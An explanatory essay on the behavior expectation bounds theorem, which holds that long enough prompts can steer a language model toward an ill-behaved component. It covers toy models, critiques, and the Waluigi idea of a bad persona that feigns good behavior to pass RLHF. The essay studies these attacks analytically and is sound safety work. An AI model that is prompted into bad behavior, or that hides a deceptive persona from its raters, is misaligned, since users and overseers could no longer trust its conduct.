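# Distinguishability and prior weight in behavior expectation bounds for language models

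## What the bound claims and the terms it uses

Behavior expectation bounds are a mathematical framework for studying how far a prompt, the text a user gives a language model, can push the model into bad behavior. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduced the framework. Its central theorem concerns a model that contains, within the range of text it can produce, a component that behaves badly whatever text comes before. If this component differs enough from the rest of the model, some prompt brings the whole model's behavior close to the component's. This holds however small the component's share of the model is, as long as it isn't zero, so training that makes the bad behavior rarer without eliminating the component only lengthens the prompt that the theorem guarantees.

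The result is conditional, although the wording of its first version somewhat obscured this. In the abstract of the April 2023 preprint, which has the same title, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) made the claim for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model". The 2024 abstract keeps the sentence and adds that the proof holds "within the limits of this framework". The addition matters because a model may produce an occasional rude sentence without containing a persistently rude component, and the theorem does not apply to such a model. The bound's relevance to real systems therefore depends on whether they meet its assumptions about probability distributions.

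### Models, prompts and behavior scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Real models do this in chunks of a few letters, but the framework uses the sentence as its unit. If a model opens with a certain sentence with probability 0.1 and follows it with a certain second sentence with probability 0.3, the two-sentence text has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Longer texts work the same way. P denotes the whole distribution. A prompt fixes the beginning of the text, and the model draws its response from the conditional distribution P(· | prompt), which covers only the possible continuations. The prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, so it can only select a different conditional distribution.

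The framework rates behavior with a behavior score, a function that assigns every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behavior. A sentence can score well on one kind and badly on another. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues give the example of a sentence that urges the listener to see a doctor but opens with an insult, which is helpful but impolite, and another that kindly suggests giving up the attempt to quit smoking, which is polite but harmful. They assume that every sentence has a correct score, but acknowledge that in practice judgments can be ambiguous and can depend on the length of the text being judged.

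The model's behavior after a prompt is the average score of its next sentence, with each possible sentence weighted by its probability. Suppose a language has only two sentences, an insult that scores −1 and a courtesy that scores +1. A model that produces the insult with probability 0.25 has an average score of 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = 0.5. The average covers only one sentence, so a response that begins badly and then recovers would still count as bad unless one redefines the unit as a paragraph or a whole answer.

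### The mixture and its prior weight

The framework's main modeling assumption is that the model's distribution is a mixture of two components:

P = αP− + (1 − α)P+

Here P− is the ill-behaved component, P+ is the well-behaved component, and α, a number strictly between 0 and 1, is the prior weight of P−. A mixture generates text by picking a component at random, P− with probability α, and then drawing the entire text from that component. The argument depends on this choice happening only once, because the beginning of a text is then evidence about which component will generate the rest. If the choice were made independently before every sentence, the sentences so far would give no evidence about which component will generate the next one.

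In the toy language, P− produces the insult with probability 0.8 and the courtesy with probability 0.2 at every step, regardless of what came before. P+ produces the insult with probability 0.1 and the courtesy with probability 0.9, again at every step. The average score of P− is −0.6 and that of P+ is +0.8. With a prior weight of α = 0.01, the unprompted model averages 0.01 × (−0.6) + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, so it is well behaved by this measure.

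The weight α can differ from the chance of a bad sentence, though the two are easy to confuse. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Wolf, Wies and colleagues describe α as the "zero shot probability of negative behavior", meaning the probability before any prompt. In the toy model, the chance of opening with an insult is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.107, which is more than ten times α. Most of those insults come from P+, which is usually polite but sometimes opens with an insult, so α can't be determined by counting bad outputs.

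A model's distribution can be split in many ways, for instance by the sources of the training text, and no single split is the correct one. Each split has its own α. The theorem needs only one split that meets its conditions, which concern the two quantities defined below.

### Badness level and distinguishability

The badness level γ is a negative number that the average score of P− never exceeds, whatever the prompt. Formally, the least upper bound of that average over all prompts must be at most γ. The toy language easily meets this condition with γ = −0.6, because P− has no memory and its average is −0.6 after any text. For a component with memory, the condition is strict. If P− were rude after almost every prompt but civil after one particular apology, that single exception would make the condition fail for every negative γ.

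The remaining quantity measures how different the two components are, and it rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take text from one distribution, compute the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that this distribution gives to the text and the probability that the other gives to it, and average over all the texts that the first distribution might produce. For the two toy components, with text from P−, the divergence is

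0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36 nats.

All the formulas here use natural logarithms, so they give results in nats. One nat corresponds to a probability ratio of e, about 2.7, and a ratio of ten to about 2.3 nats. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the same calculation with text from P+ instead of P− gives 1.15 nats. The framework uses the divergence of P− from P+ because the prompts in the argument are texts that P− would produce.

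Distinguishability, β, is a lower bound on this divergence. Wolf and colleagues call P− β-distinguishable from P+ if, for every n ≥ 0, the KL divergence between the two components' distributions over the next sentence exceeds β when averaged over n-sentence texts generated by P−. In the toy language the divergence is 1.36 nats at every step, so any β below that value qualifies.

The condition on γ is stricter than the one on β because it must hold after every prompt, including prompts that P− would hardly ever produce. The condition on β concerns an average over text from P−, so the components may resemble each other after some of these texts if they stay far enough apart after the others. Wolf and colleagues' preprint required the divergence to exceed β after every prompt, but the published version requires this only on average. The average must still exceed β for long texts as well as short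 ones, even after a hundred sentences of bad behavior, when P+ has ample context from which to predict more of the same.

### How a prompt shifts the weights

Once a prompt is in place, α no longer describes the balance between the components. Its successor is the posterior weight, the probability that the text comes from P− given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the rule takes its simplest form in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

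log-odds of P− after the prompt = log(α/(1 − α)) + log(P−(prompt)/P+(prompt))

The first term is fixed in advance, so the prompt affects only the second, which is positive when P− assigns the prompt a higher probability than P+ does. In their summary for general readers in *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) refer to prompts that are "more typical" of the ill-behaved components. The second term measures exactly how much more typical they are.

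In the toy model with α = 0.01, the log-odds of P− start at log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60. If the prompt is one insult, which has probability 0.8 under P− and 0.1 under P+, the log-odds rise by log 8 = 2.08 to −2.52. The odds are then e^(−2.52), or about 0.081, and dividing them by one plus the odds gives P− a posterior weight of about 7.5 percent, up from 1 percent. Each further insult adds another 2.08 to the log-odds. The average score of the next sentence follows from the posterior weight, since the prompted model is a mixture of the same two components with the new weights.

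| Insults in the prompt | Log-odds of P− | Posterior weight of P− | Average score of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% | 0.79 |
| 1 | −2.52 | 7.5% | 0.70 |
| 2 | −0.44 | 39.3% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 83.8% | −0.37 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 97.6% | −0.57 |

Each insult raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the first barely changes the average score, and most of the drop comes with the second and third. A courtesy in the prompt changes the log-odds by log(0.2/0.9) = −1.50, which undoes most of the effect of one insult.

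The log-ratio that each sentence adds to the log-odds is the quantity that the KL divergence averages, so if the prompt is drawn from P−, each sentence raises the log-odds of P− by more than β on average. Individual sentences can still lower the log-odds. In the toy language, a sentence drawn from P− has a one in five chance of being a courtesy, and each courtesy lowers them. But the expected total after n sentences exceeds nβ, which grows without limit as n grows, so it is eventually enough to overcome any fixed prior on P−, however small.

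### The theorem

With the terms in place, the result itself is short. Theorem 1 (numbered 3.1 in the conference version) assumes a model P that splits into αP− + (1 − α)P+ with α above zero, where the average score of P− stays at or below γ after every prompt and P− is β-distinguishable from P+. Then for any margin ε above zero there is a prompt after which the model's average score lies below γ + ε, and the length of this prompt, in sentences, is

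(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof builds the prompt from sentences in P−, following the updating rule. In the preprint, Wolf and colleagues stated only how the prompt's length grows with α, β and ε; the explicit formula came later. The formula depends on the logarithm of the prior weight α, so each tenfold reduction in α adds the same amount, about 2.3 nats of evidence. Distinguishability, β, divides the whole expression. The badness level γ determines how bad the behavior becomes but does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect the number of sentences needed.

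The theorem guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding one. The construction draws on P−, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a real model. In their experiments, they use models fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins. An appendix to their paper goes further, showing that most sufficiently long texts from P− would work as misaligning prompts, under an additional assumption about how much the log-ratio varies.

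The formula is also an upper bound on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work too. In the toy model with ε = 0.1, the formula gives seven sentences, but the table shows that four insults are enough. A large value therefore does not show that a model is safe against short prompts.

### The questions in dispute

Most of the models that people worry about were trained further after they learned to predict text. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a method in which developers turn people's rankings of a model's answers into a numerical reward, then tune the model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) surveys the wider family of post-training methods to which RLHF now belongs. An assistant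 model is a language model that developers have trained with RLHF or a similar method to answer users helpfully and refuse harmful requests.

The dispute is over whether assistant models satisfy the theorem's premises, not whether the theorem follows from them. The first question is whether an assistant model contains a component P−, with a positive weight and an average score that stays negative after every prompt, or only produces bad sentences now and then.

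If the model does contain a badly behaved component, each additional sentence of bad text might keep adding evidence that distinguishes it from the well-behaved component at a rate above some fixed β. Alternatively, the well-behaved component might soon start to predict such text from the context, so that later sentences add little evidence.

RLHF may lower α by making bad answers rarer, which would lengthen the guaranteed prompt. But it may also raise β by sharpening the contrast between good and bad behavior, which would shorten the prompt. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it does both, and they leave as an open conjecture that RLHF could make bad behavior easier to reach by prompting.

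## The case that aligned models meet the conditions

Wolf and colleagues argue only indirectly that real models contain an ill-behaved component, because they cannot extract one. They draw on how models learn from text, earlier work on personas and in-context learning, and an experiment with the internal representations of two language models from Meta's LLaMA family.

### Training text as a sum of sources

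A language model learns from a collection of encyclopedias, news sites, forums, novels and much else, and it assigns probabilities to texts according to the statistics of that collection. If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the texts, and Pᵢ is the distribution of texts from that source, the whole distribution is the weighted sum

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

Wolf and colleagues get two components by sorting the sources into a worse-behaved and a better-behaved group. The prior weight α is the worse group's total share, and P− is the average of that group's distributions, weighted by their shares.

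Suppose 90 percent of the text comes from sources with an average behavior score of +0.8, 8 percent from gossip sites averaging +0.1, and 2 percent from a hate forum averaging −0.7. If P− contains only the forum, α is 0.02 and P− averages −0.7. Adding the gossip sites raises α to 0.10, but P− then averages (0.08 × 0.1 + 0.02 × (−0.7))/0.10 = −0.06. The larger group also fails the condition on γ, which must hold after every prompt. A prompt that reads like gossip shifts the weight within P− towards the gossip sites, and the average turns positive. If every source in a group stays at or below γ, the group does too, because its score is always a weighted average of the sources' scores.

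Any distribution can be grouped into two components this way. The model's average score is the weighted average of the components' scores, so one component must behave at least as badly as the whole model. But in a model that averages +0.8, the worse component might still average +0.5. The argument must therefore also assume that some source in the training text stays bad in every context. This is plausible for a forum whose members insult each other on every subject, but less so for bad medical advice, which often appears in otherwise ordinary text.

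The argument also fits a model that has only been pretrained better than an assistant model, whose distribution no longer matches the training text. Wolf and colleagues mainly have assistant models in mind, and they treat alignment as reducing bad behavior to "a small but nonzero fraction of the probability space". On this view, RLHF keeps the components the model learned from the sources of its training text and lowers the weight of the bad ones. That may be right, but the origin of the training text doesn't establish it, since RLHF could instead change how the model continues a bad text.

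### Why the mixture covers whole texts

Wolf and colleagues stress that their mixture applies to the probability of a whole text, not of each reply. If the model mixed the components afresh for every reply, a hundred insults in the prompt would not affect the next one. In a mixture over whole texts, the prompt shifts the posterior weight, so the next reply depends on what came before. Wolf and colleagues see this as support for the assumption, because real models also depend strongly on their context.

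A model can depend on context without being a suitable mixture, however. A model contains a given P− with weight α only if

P(text) ≥ α × P−(text) for every text,

since otherwise P+ would have to assign some texts a negative probability. Taking logarithms, the model's log-probability for a text can fall short of P−'s by at most log(1/α) nats, however long the text is. With α = 0.01 the limit is 4.6 nats, for a sentence or for a book. A model that has learned its training distribution exactly meets this condition for every source, with α equal to the source's share.

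A model can depend on context without meeting the theorem's conditions. One example is a model that takes account only of the previous sentence. It produces an insult with probability 0.3 after an insult, and with probability 0.05 after a courtesy or at the start. Its average score therefore never falls below 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = 0.4. If P− is a component that always insults, it gives n insults in a row a probability of 1, while the model gives them 0.05 × 0.3ⁿ⁻¹. The model's probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no positive α satisfies the inequality for every n. No other P− works either, because if one met the theorem's conditions, some prompt would bring the model's average score below zero, but that average is always at least 0.4.

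Real models can only take in texts up to a certain length, the context window. Within that window, any model that gives every text nonzero probability contains the always-insulting component with some positive α, but that α may be too small to matter. If the previous-sentence model has a window of 100 sentences, log(1/α) is about 122 nats and β is about 1.2. For ε = 0.1, the theorem's formula then gives a prompt of about 105 sentences, which doesn't fit. The theorem's relevance to an assistant model depends on whether the model's shortfall on bad text levels off after a few sentences or keeps growing.

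### Personas inferred from text

Wolf and colleagues cite two works on personas as signs that real models have such components. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model trained on documents by many people learns to infer what kind of author produced the text so far, and that this inference shapes the text it generates next.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists propositions that its single author believes, so the encyclopedia is by construction a mixture over whole texts. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels. A linear classifier identified the type of author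 with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time.

The 98 percent may be close to the best possible result. If A and B are equal in size and share no propositions, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set. About 2 percent of all articles are therefore misleading at that point. On the same assumptions, the encyclopedia meets every condition of the theorem. Propositions from A score −1, those from B score +1, and P− stands for the A-type authors, so α is 1/3 and γ is −1. The first proposition from A in an article is four times as probable under P− as under the rest of the mixture. Each later one is twice as probable, because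 the only remaining alternative is an author who believes everything. Any β below log 2, or 0.69 nats, therefore qualifies, and after four propositions from A the average score is −0.94.

The evidence from real text is less clear. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favorable, and the experimenters could control the tone of generated reviews by fixing that unit at an extreme value. Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans that invite popular misconceptions. About 38 percent of a model's answers were truthful with a standard prompt, 58 percent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor, and less than 20 percent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the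 last two prompts contained information about the test questions, so Andreas interprets the changes as the result of an inference about the author.

A mixture would produce this kind of shift, and of the results Andreas collects, the TruthfulQA one most resembles what the theorem describes. But the theorem also implies that longer prompts bring the model arbitrarily close to the bad component, and comparing a few fixed prompts can't test that. Andreas writes that real models do not infer an author's state as cleanly as his toy network does, and that the experiments reveal only narrow slices of beliefs and goals. He also doesn't claim that any inferred author would keep behaving badly after every possible prompt.

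*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the mathematics by describing a language model as a superposition of text-generating processes, each with a prior weight that the prompt updates in a "roughly-bayesian way". Nardo mainly claims that training a model to have some good property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo gives several reasons for it: texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it, a detailed description of a character needs only a few changes to describe its opposite, and stories tend to pair heroes with villains. Nardo also argues that RLHF would not remove an opposite character that hides its nature, because it gives the answers that human raters reward.

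If Nardo is right, a bad component can survive RLHF, as Wolf and colleagues suppose, but it does not meet the theorem's condition on γ. A waluigi pretends to be good, so after a long polite conversation its next sentence will probably be polite too, and its average score there is positive. The argument may be repairable, since the proof uses the condition only at the prompt that it constructs. It might be enough for the character to stay bad once it has dropped the pretense. One would then have to show that some long text both strongly favors P− and ends with the pretense dropped, which would take an extra assumption about how much the log-ratio varies.

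Nardo also tentatively conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the waluigi in control, since a single bad reply rules out the good character but no good reply rules out the waluigi. Exact Bayesian updating does not support this. If a waluigi misbehaves in one reply out of ten and the good character never does, each good reply multiplies the waluigi's odds by 0.9, and twenty of them reduce even odds to about 1 to 8. Nardo cites reported conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence but gives no measurements. The theorem does not depend on the conjecture, because it concerns a prompt chosen to favor P−, not how an ordinary conversation develops.

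### The theory behind the proof

The proof adapts a theory of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Wies, Levine and Shashua, who also co-wrote the paper on behavior expectation bounds, presented this theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They used PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given probability. They assumed that the pretraining distribution is a mixture of latent tasks. Under this and other mild assumptions, they proved that a model can learn these tasks efficiently from its prompt, even though a string of examples looks very different from the pretraining text.

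Wolf and colleagues replace the tasks with kinds of behavior and the examples with sentences of bad text. Learning the task then corresponds to converging on P−. Wies and colleagues had assumed that the examples are nearly independent, which suits a list of separate exercises better than continuous text. Wolf and colleagues relax this assumption, so each sentence in their prompts may depend on those before it.

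The parallel makes the mixture a defensible modeling choice, but it isn't independent evidence for the mixture, because Wies and colleagues also assume one. Some experiments on in-context learning build a mixture into the training data, as in the linear regression problems that *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats as finite mixtures of tasks. In the theorem's defense, assistant models still learn harmless tasks from their prompts, so RLHF seems to leave much of the mechanism intact for those tasks. But developers train these models specifically to refuse harmful requests, so the ability to pick up a new format from a few examples is weak evidence of how such a model responds to a long run of bad text.

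### Clusters of good and bad statements

The only direct evidence from inside a model in this part of the case comes from an experiment on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Wolf and colleagues used a dataset by Perez and colleagues that covers more than 100 behaviors, with 500 statements expressing the desired behavior and 500 expressing the undesired one for each. They removed the yes-or-no question that surrounds each statement in the dataset, in case it contributed to the clustering. They ran the statements through the model and recorded the representation of the last token, which is the list of numbers the model uses to predict the next token. For each of 100 behaviors, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary separating two groups of points by the widest margin.

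| Behavior | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Anti-immigration | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Believes it is a moral patient | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| Desire for acquiring power | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Believes it is not being watched by humans | 92.8% | 93% |
| Mean over 100 behaviors | 95.18% | 95.61% |

The standard deviation across behaviors was 4.74 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.52 for the larger. Wolf and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on four fifths of the statements and tests it on the rest. Testing on held-out statements matters because a classifier given thousands of numbers per statement could easily memorize a thousand labels.

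These results are good evidence that the models represent the difference between the two kinds of statement, which isn't surprising, since predicting what follows requires it. Some of the accuracy may come from characteristic words. A comparison with a classifier that uses only the words would test this. Both models were only pretrained, so the experiment does not test how RLHF affects the clusters.

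Being able to classify a model's internal states does not show that the model generates text as a mixture. The previous-sentence model described above has to represent whether the last sentence was an insult or a courtesy, because its next sentence depends on it. A classifier could detect this with perfect accuracy, yet the model has no ill-behaved component of the kind the theorem requires. Andreas's encyclopedia experiment went further than the clustering experiment, because he changed the network's internal state and observed a change in the text. But changing the previous-sentence model's internal state would also change its text, so this result does not show a mixture either.

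### From clusters to a mixture

Wolf and colleagues try to close this gap with a calculation. They take a representation r and write it as r = r₊ + r₋, where r₋ is the representation of a prompt from the bad cluster and r₊ is whatever remains. The model's last layer turns a representation into one score per token, called a logit. Because that step is linear, the logit of each token is also a sum g + b, with g coming from r₊ and b from r₋. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, Z:

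P(token) = e^(g+b)/Z.

An exponential of a sum isn't a sum of exponentials, so this does not split into a good and a bad part directly. Wolf and colleagues therefore expand it as a power series. They assign the terms that contain only b to the bad component and all the others, including the constant 1 and the terms that mix g with b, to the good one. The bad terms add up to

αP−(token) = (b + b²/2! + b³/3! + …)/Z = (e^b − 1)/Z.

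The paper then argues that the bad part isn't negligible. For a token with b greater than g, if (g/b)e^b is less than η, the bad part is at least 1/(2 + η) times the good part. With η = 1, the bad part supplies at least a quarter of the token's probability. The condition becomes very hard to meet as b grows. With η = 1, g must be below about 0.15 when b = 3 and below about 0.03 when b = 5.

A more basic problem is that P− gives a token a negative probability when b is negative, because e^b − 1 is then negative too. One can avoid this by adding one constant to all the b values and another to all the g values until none is negative. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every logit. But the weight α then depends on the constants, as a language with two tokens shows.

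| | b (insult, courtesy) | g (insult, courtesy) | Model's probabilities | Bad part of each | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2, −1 | 0, 3 | 50%, 50% | 43%, −4% | 0.39 |
| b raised by 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 50%, 50% | 48%, 0% | 0.48 |
| g also raised by 2 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 50%, 50% | 6%, 0% | 0.06 |

The model's output is the same in every row, but α varies by a factor of more than seven. The calculation also makes little use of the clusters, since one can subtract any r₋ from any r and call the remainder r₊, whether or not the model separates good statements from bad ones.

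Even a valid split would cover only one token after one prompt, while the theorem needs a split of whole texts. At the next token the model has a new representation, and the expansion gives new components with a new weight. To form a single P− over whole texts, the weight would have to follow Bayes' rule from token to token, rising whenever P− gave the last token a higher probability than the whole model did. The expansion does not ensure this. Without that update, the components are in effect mixed anew at every token, an arrangement that Wolf and colleagues reject when they define the mixture over whole texts. The weight is also calculated after the model has received a prompt, so it is not an estimate of the prior weight.

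Wolf and colleagues conclude from the appendix that their assumptions are relevant to real models. In the discussion they are more reserved, and leave to future work the question of whether the distributions of actual models decompose in this way.

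## The objection that the mixture assumption does the work

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized the April 2023 preprint in an online discussion. He first argued that the theorem was false. He withdrew that argument after a commenter named Lukas pointed out a mistake in it, but still thought the theorem taught him nothing. Another comment there traced the result to the mixture assumption.

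### A counterexample and its flaw

Shah doubted the abstract's claim that some prompt can trigger any behavior with a finite probability. To refute the theorem as well, he described a model that can write only three sentences, A, B and C. At the start of a text, the model writes A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. After any text, it writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. C scores −1, and the other two score +1. C can therefore appear only at the beginning, so any prompt prevents it.

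Shah split this model into P+, which always writes A, and P−, which opens with C and then writes B forever, with α = 0.2. The two components never write the same sentence, so the KL divergence between them is infinite and any β qualifies. Without a prompt, P− has an average score of −1. Shah concluded that the model met the theorem's conditions with γ = −1, although no prompt brings the model's average score near −1.

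Lukas replied that the condition on γ has to hold after every prompt. After the text C, P− writes B, which is a good sentence. Lukas gave the average score after C as 0. It is +1 with Shah's scores, but either value breaks the condition. Shah agreed that he had misread the definition. He had read the supremum over prompts (the least upper bound) as an infimum (the greatest lower bound), so he thought a single prompt with a bad continuation was enough to meet the condition.

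Shah's split also fails because a mixture picks its component only once. His mixture could therefore write only texts made up entirely of A, or texts that open with C and continue with B. But his model writes A followed by B, which neither component can produce, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It can do this because it in effect picks a component again before every sentence.

Even so, the example refutes the looser statements of the result. In the preprint's introduction, Wolf and colleagues state the theorem informally as saying that if a model has a finite probability of negative behavior, some prompt makes it behave negatively with probability 1. Shah's model behaves negatively with probability 0.2 without a prompt, and no prompt raises that probability. The sentence in the abstract fails for the same reason, if "finite" means "greater than zero". The formal theorem is weaker, even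 for models that meet its conditions. In the toy language of insults and courtesies, where γ is −0.6, it guarantees a prompt after which the model writes insults about 80 percent of the time.

### The objection that remained

After conceding the mistake, Shah gave a rough summary of the theorem: if bad behavior is possible after every prompt, and a prompt can always supply more evidence for it, then a long enough prompt makes bad behavior probable. He did not feel he had learned anything from this.

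The more specific objection is that the assumptions about the mixture leave little to prove. If P = αP− + (1 − α)P+ holds for whole texts, there is a hidden variable, either good or bad, that is set before the first sentence and never changes. The model's predictions are then those of an observer who knows both components but not which one is producing the text, and who updates by Bayes' rule after each sentence. Since P− is bad in every context, an adversary only has to keep supplying sentences that P− would produce.

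The mixture assumption concerns only the probabilities the model assigns. The model need not represent the hidden variable internally or compute a posterior, as long as its outputs match those of an observer who does both.

It is a weak objection by itself to say that a conclusion follows easily from its assumptions. A reader who accepts the mixture might still not guess that making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9 nats to the evidence needed. A more serious problem is that the assumption is nearly as hard to check as the conclusion. Showing that a real model contains a suitable P− would require knowing how the model continues bad texts of every length, and anyone who knew that could determine the effect of a bad prompt without the theorem.

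According to the same comment, the theorem has some value because it makes precise what follows if a language model infers which character it is playing, and people who discuss the Waluigi effect often talk as if it does. On this reading, the theorem is a modest result in learning theory whose relevance depends on a substantial assumption about language models. The comment describes two kinds of model for which the assumption fails.

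### A model that ignores its prompt

One of these models generates text independently of its prompt. For each sentence, it samples from a bad distribution with a fixed probability and from a good one otherwise. Bad behavior is possible after every prompt, and the bad sentences can be arbitrarily different from the good ones, but no prompt makes bad behavior more likely.

A constructed example, not taken from the discussion or the paper, shows what happens to the theorem in this case. Suppose that the context window holds N = 100 sentences, including the response, and that each sentence is bad with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. Bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, so the average score is 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (+1) = 0.98 after every prompt.

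Within this window, the model contains an ill-behaved component. Let P− always write a bad sentence, whatever came before, so that γ = −1. The model produces 100 bad sentences in a row with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. The weight of P− can't exceed this, because P+ would otherwise have to assign that text a negative probability. So α = 10⁻²⁰⁰, and P+ covers all the texts that contain at least one good sentence.

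The components are also easy to tell apart. After a run of bad sentences, P− writes another with probability 1, while P+ does so with a probability just under 0.01. Each bad sentence therefore adds slightly more than log 100 nats of evidence, so β can be about 4.6. With ε = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives

(1/4.605) × (460.5 + 2.3 + 1.4) ≈ 100.8,

or 101 sentences when rounded up. The window holds only 100, and at least one of those has to be the response. All the conditions hold inside the window, and the guarantee is empty.

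In this model, the chance of a bad sentence is 0.01, but the prior weight α of the bad component is 10⁻²⁰⁰. We can therefore infer almost nothing about α from the fact that bad sentences have a nonzero chance. If the context were unlimited, no positive α would exist, because 0.01ᴺ approaches zero as N grows.

A larger window doesn't help, because for a window of N sentences the formula gives a prompt length of N + 0.8 sentences, which is always slightly too long to fit. A valid theorem couldn't guarantee a prompt that fits, because the model's average score is 0.98 after every prompt and so no such prompt exists.

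The posterior weight behaves just as the framework predicts, and the model's behavior stays the same throughout:

| Bad sentences in the prompt | Posterior weight of P− | Chance that the next sentence is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1% |
| 90 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |
| 98 | 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| 99 | 10⁻² | 1% |

Each bad sentence makes P− a hundred times more probable, but its prior weight is so small that the window fills up before P− matters. Until nearly the end, almost all of the 1 percent chance of another bad sentence comes from P+, which also produces bad sentences occasionally. After 99 bad sentences, the whole 1 percent comes from P−, because every text from P+ must contain a good sentence and so P+ can't produce another bad one.

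### Models that switch character

The theorem can also fail to apply to a model that responds strongly to its prompt. The comment's example is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state generates each sentence and may change before the next one. If the states are a good and a bad character, the text so far is stronger evidence about which of them is writing now than about which will be writing later. Much ordinary text has this structure. Novels contain dialogue between kind and cruel people, and a rude forum post may get a polite answer.

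The table shows how much switching matters in the toy language. As before, the bad character writes an insult with probability 0.8 and the good one with probability 0.1, and the bad character opens the text with probability 0.01. The character is either fixed for the whole text, as in the mixture, free to change after each sentence, or drawn anew for each sentence. In the two switching models, the good character replaces the bad one after each sentence with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The reverse change is a hundred times less likely, so the bad character writes about 1 percent of the sentences in the long run.

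| Insults in the prompt | Fixed character | Bad character leaves with probability 0.1 | Bad character leaves with probability 0.5 | Drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 3 | −0.37 | −0.21 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.57 | −0.40 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 5 | −0.60 | −0.43 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Limit for long prompts | −0.60 | −0.44 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

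*Average score of the next sentence after a prompt made up of insults.*

Without a prompt, all four models write insults about 11 percent of the time, both at the start and later on, so counting insults couldn't tell them apart. When prompted, however, one ends up as rude as its bad character, while another never becomes rude. If the probability that the bad character leaves is above roughly three in eight, no prompt brings the average below zero.

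The comment poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a switching model. The condition on γ concerns an average, so a few good sentences from P− would not violate it. But if P− includes the switches, it will almost certainly have changed to the good character after a long polite text, and its average is then positive, so the condition fails. If P− instead covers only texts in which the bad character never leaves, the condition holds, but these texts become rarer as they get longer, and the weight of P− shrinks towards zero. With a leaving probability of 0.1, the weight falls by a tenth with every further sentence.

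No choice of P− avoids this when the context is unlimited. Over a very long text, a switching model's average settles at about +0.79, whichever character began. The probability that the model writes a text whose average stays negative therefore approaches zero as the text gets longer, so a component that wrote only such texts could not keep a fixed positive weight. In a limited window the weight can be positive. With 100 sentences and a leaving probability of 0.1, the permanently bad character has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But no prompt brings this model below −0.44, so for ε = 0.1 the theorem can't guarantee a successful prompt that fits in the window.

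A model that fails the theorem's conditions can still be unsafe, because the conditions are sufficient for a misaligning prompt to exist but not necessary. For example, the model with a leaving probability of 0.1 reaches −0.40 after four insults, which most people would count as successful misalignment. The objection therefore weakens the inference from the theorem to real models, but it doesn't show that real models resist bad prompts.

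Switching in only one direction causes a different problem. Suppose the good character can turn bad but the bad one never reforms, much as Nardo conjectures about waluigis. The natural split puts texts that open with the bad character in P− and all others in P+. But P+ may turn bad later on, so after a long run of insults it predicts further insults just as P− does. Additional sentences then provide almost no evidence for telling the two components apart, and no fixed β above zero qualifies for this split. The model still becomes as bad as P−, because P+ does too.

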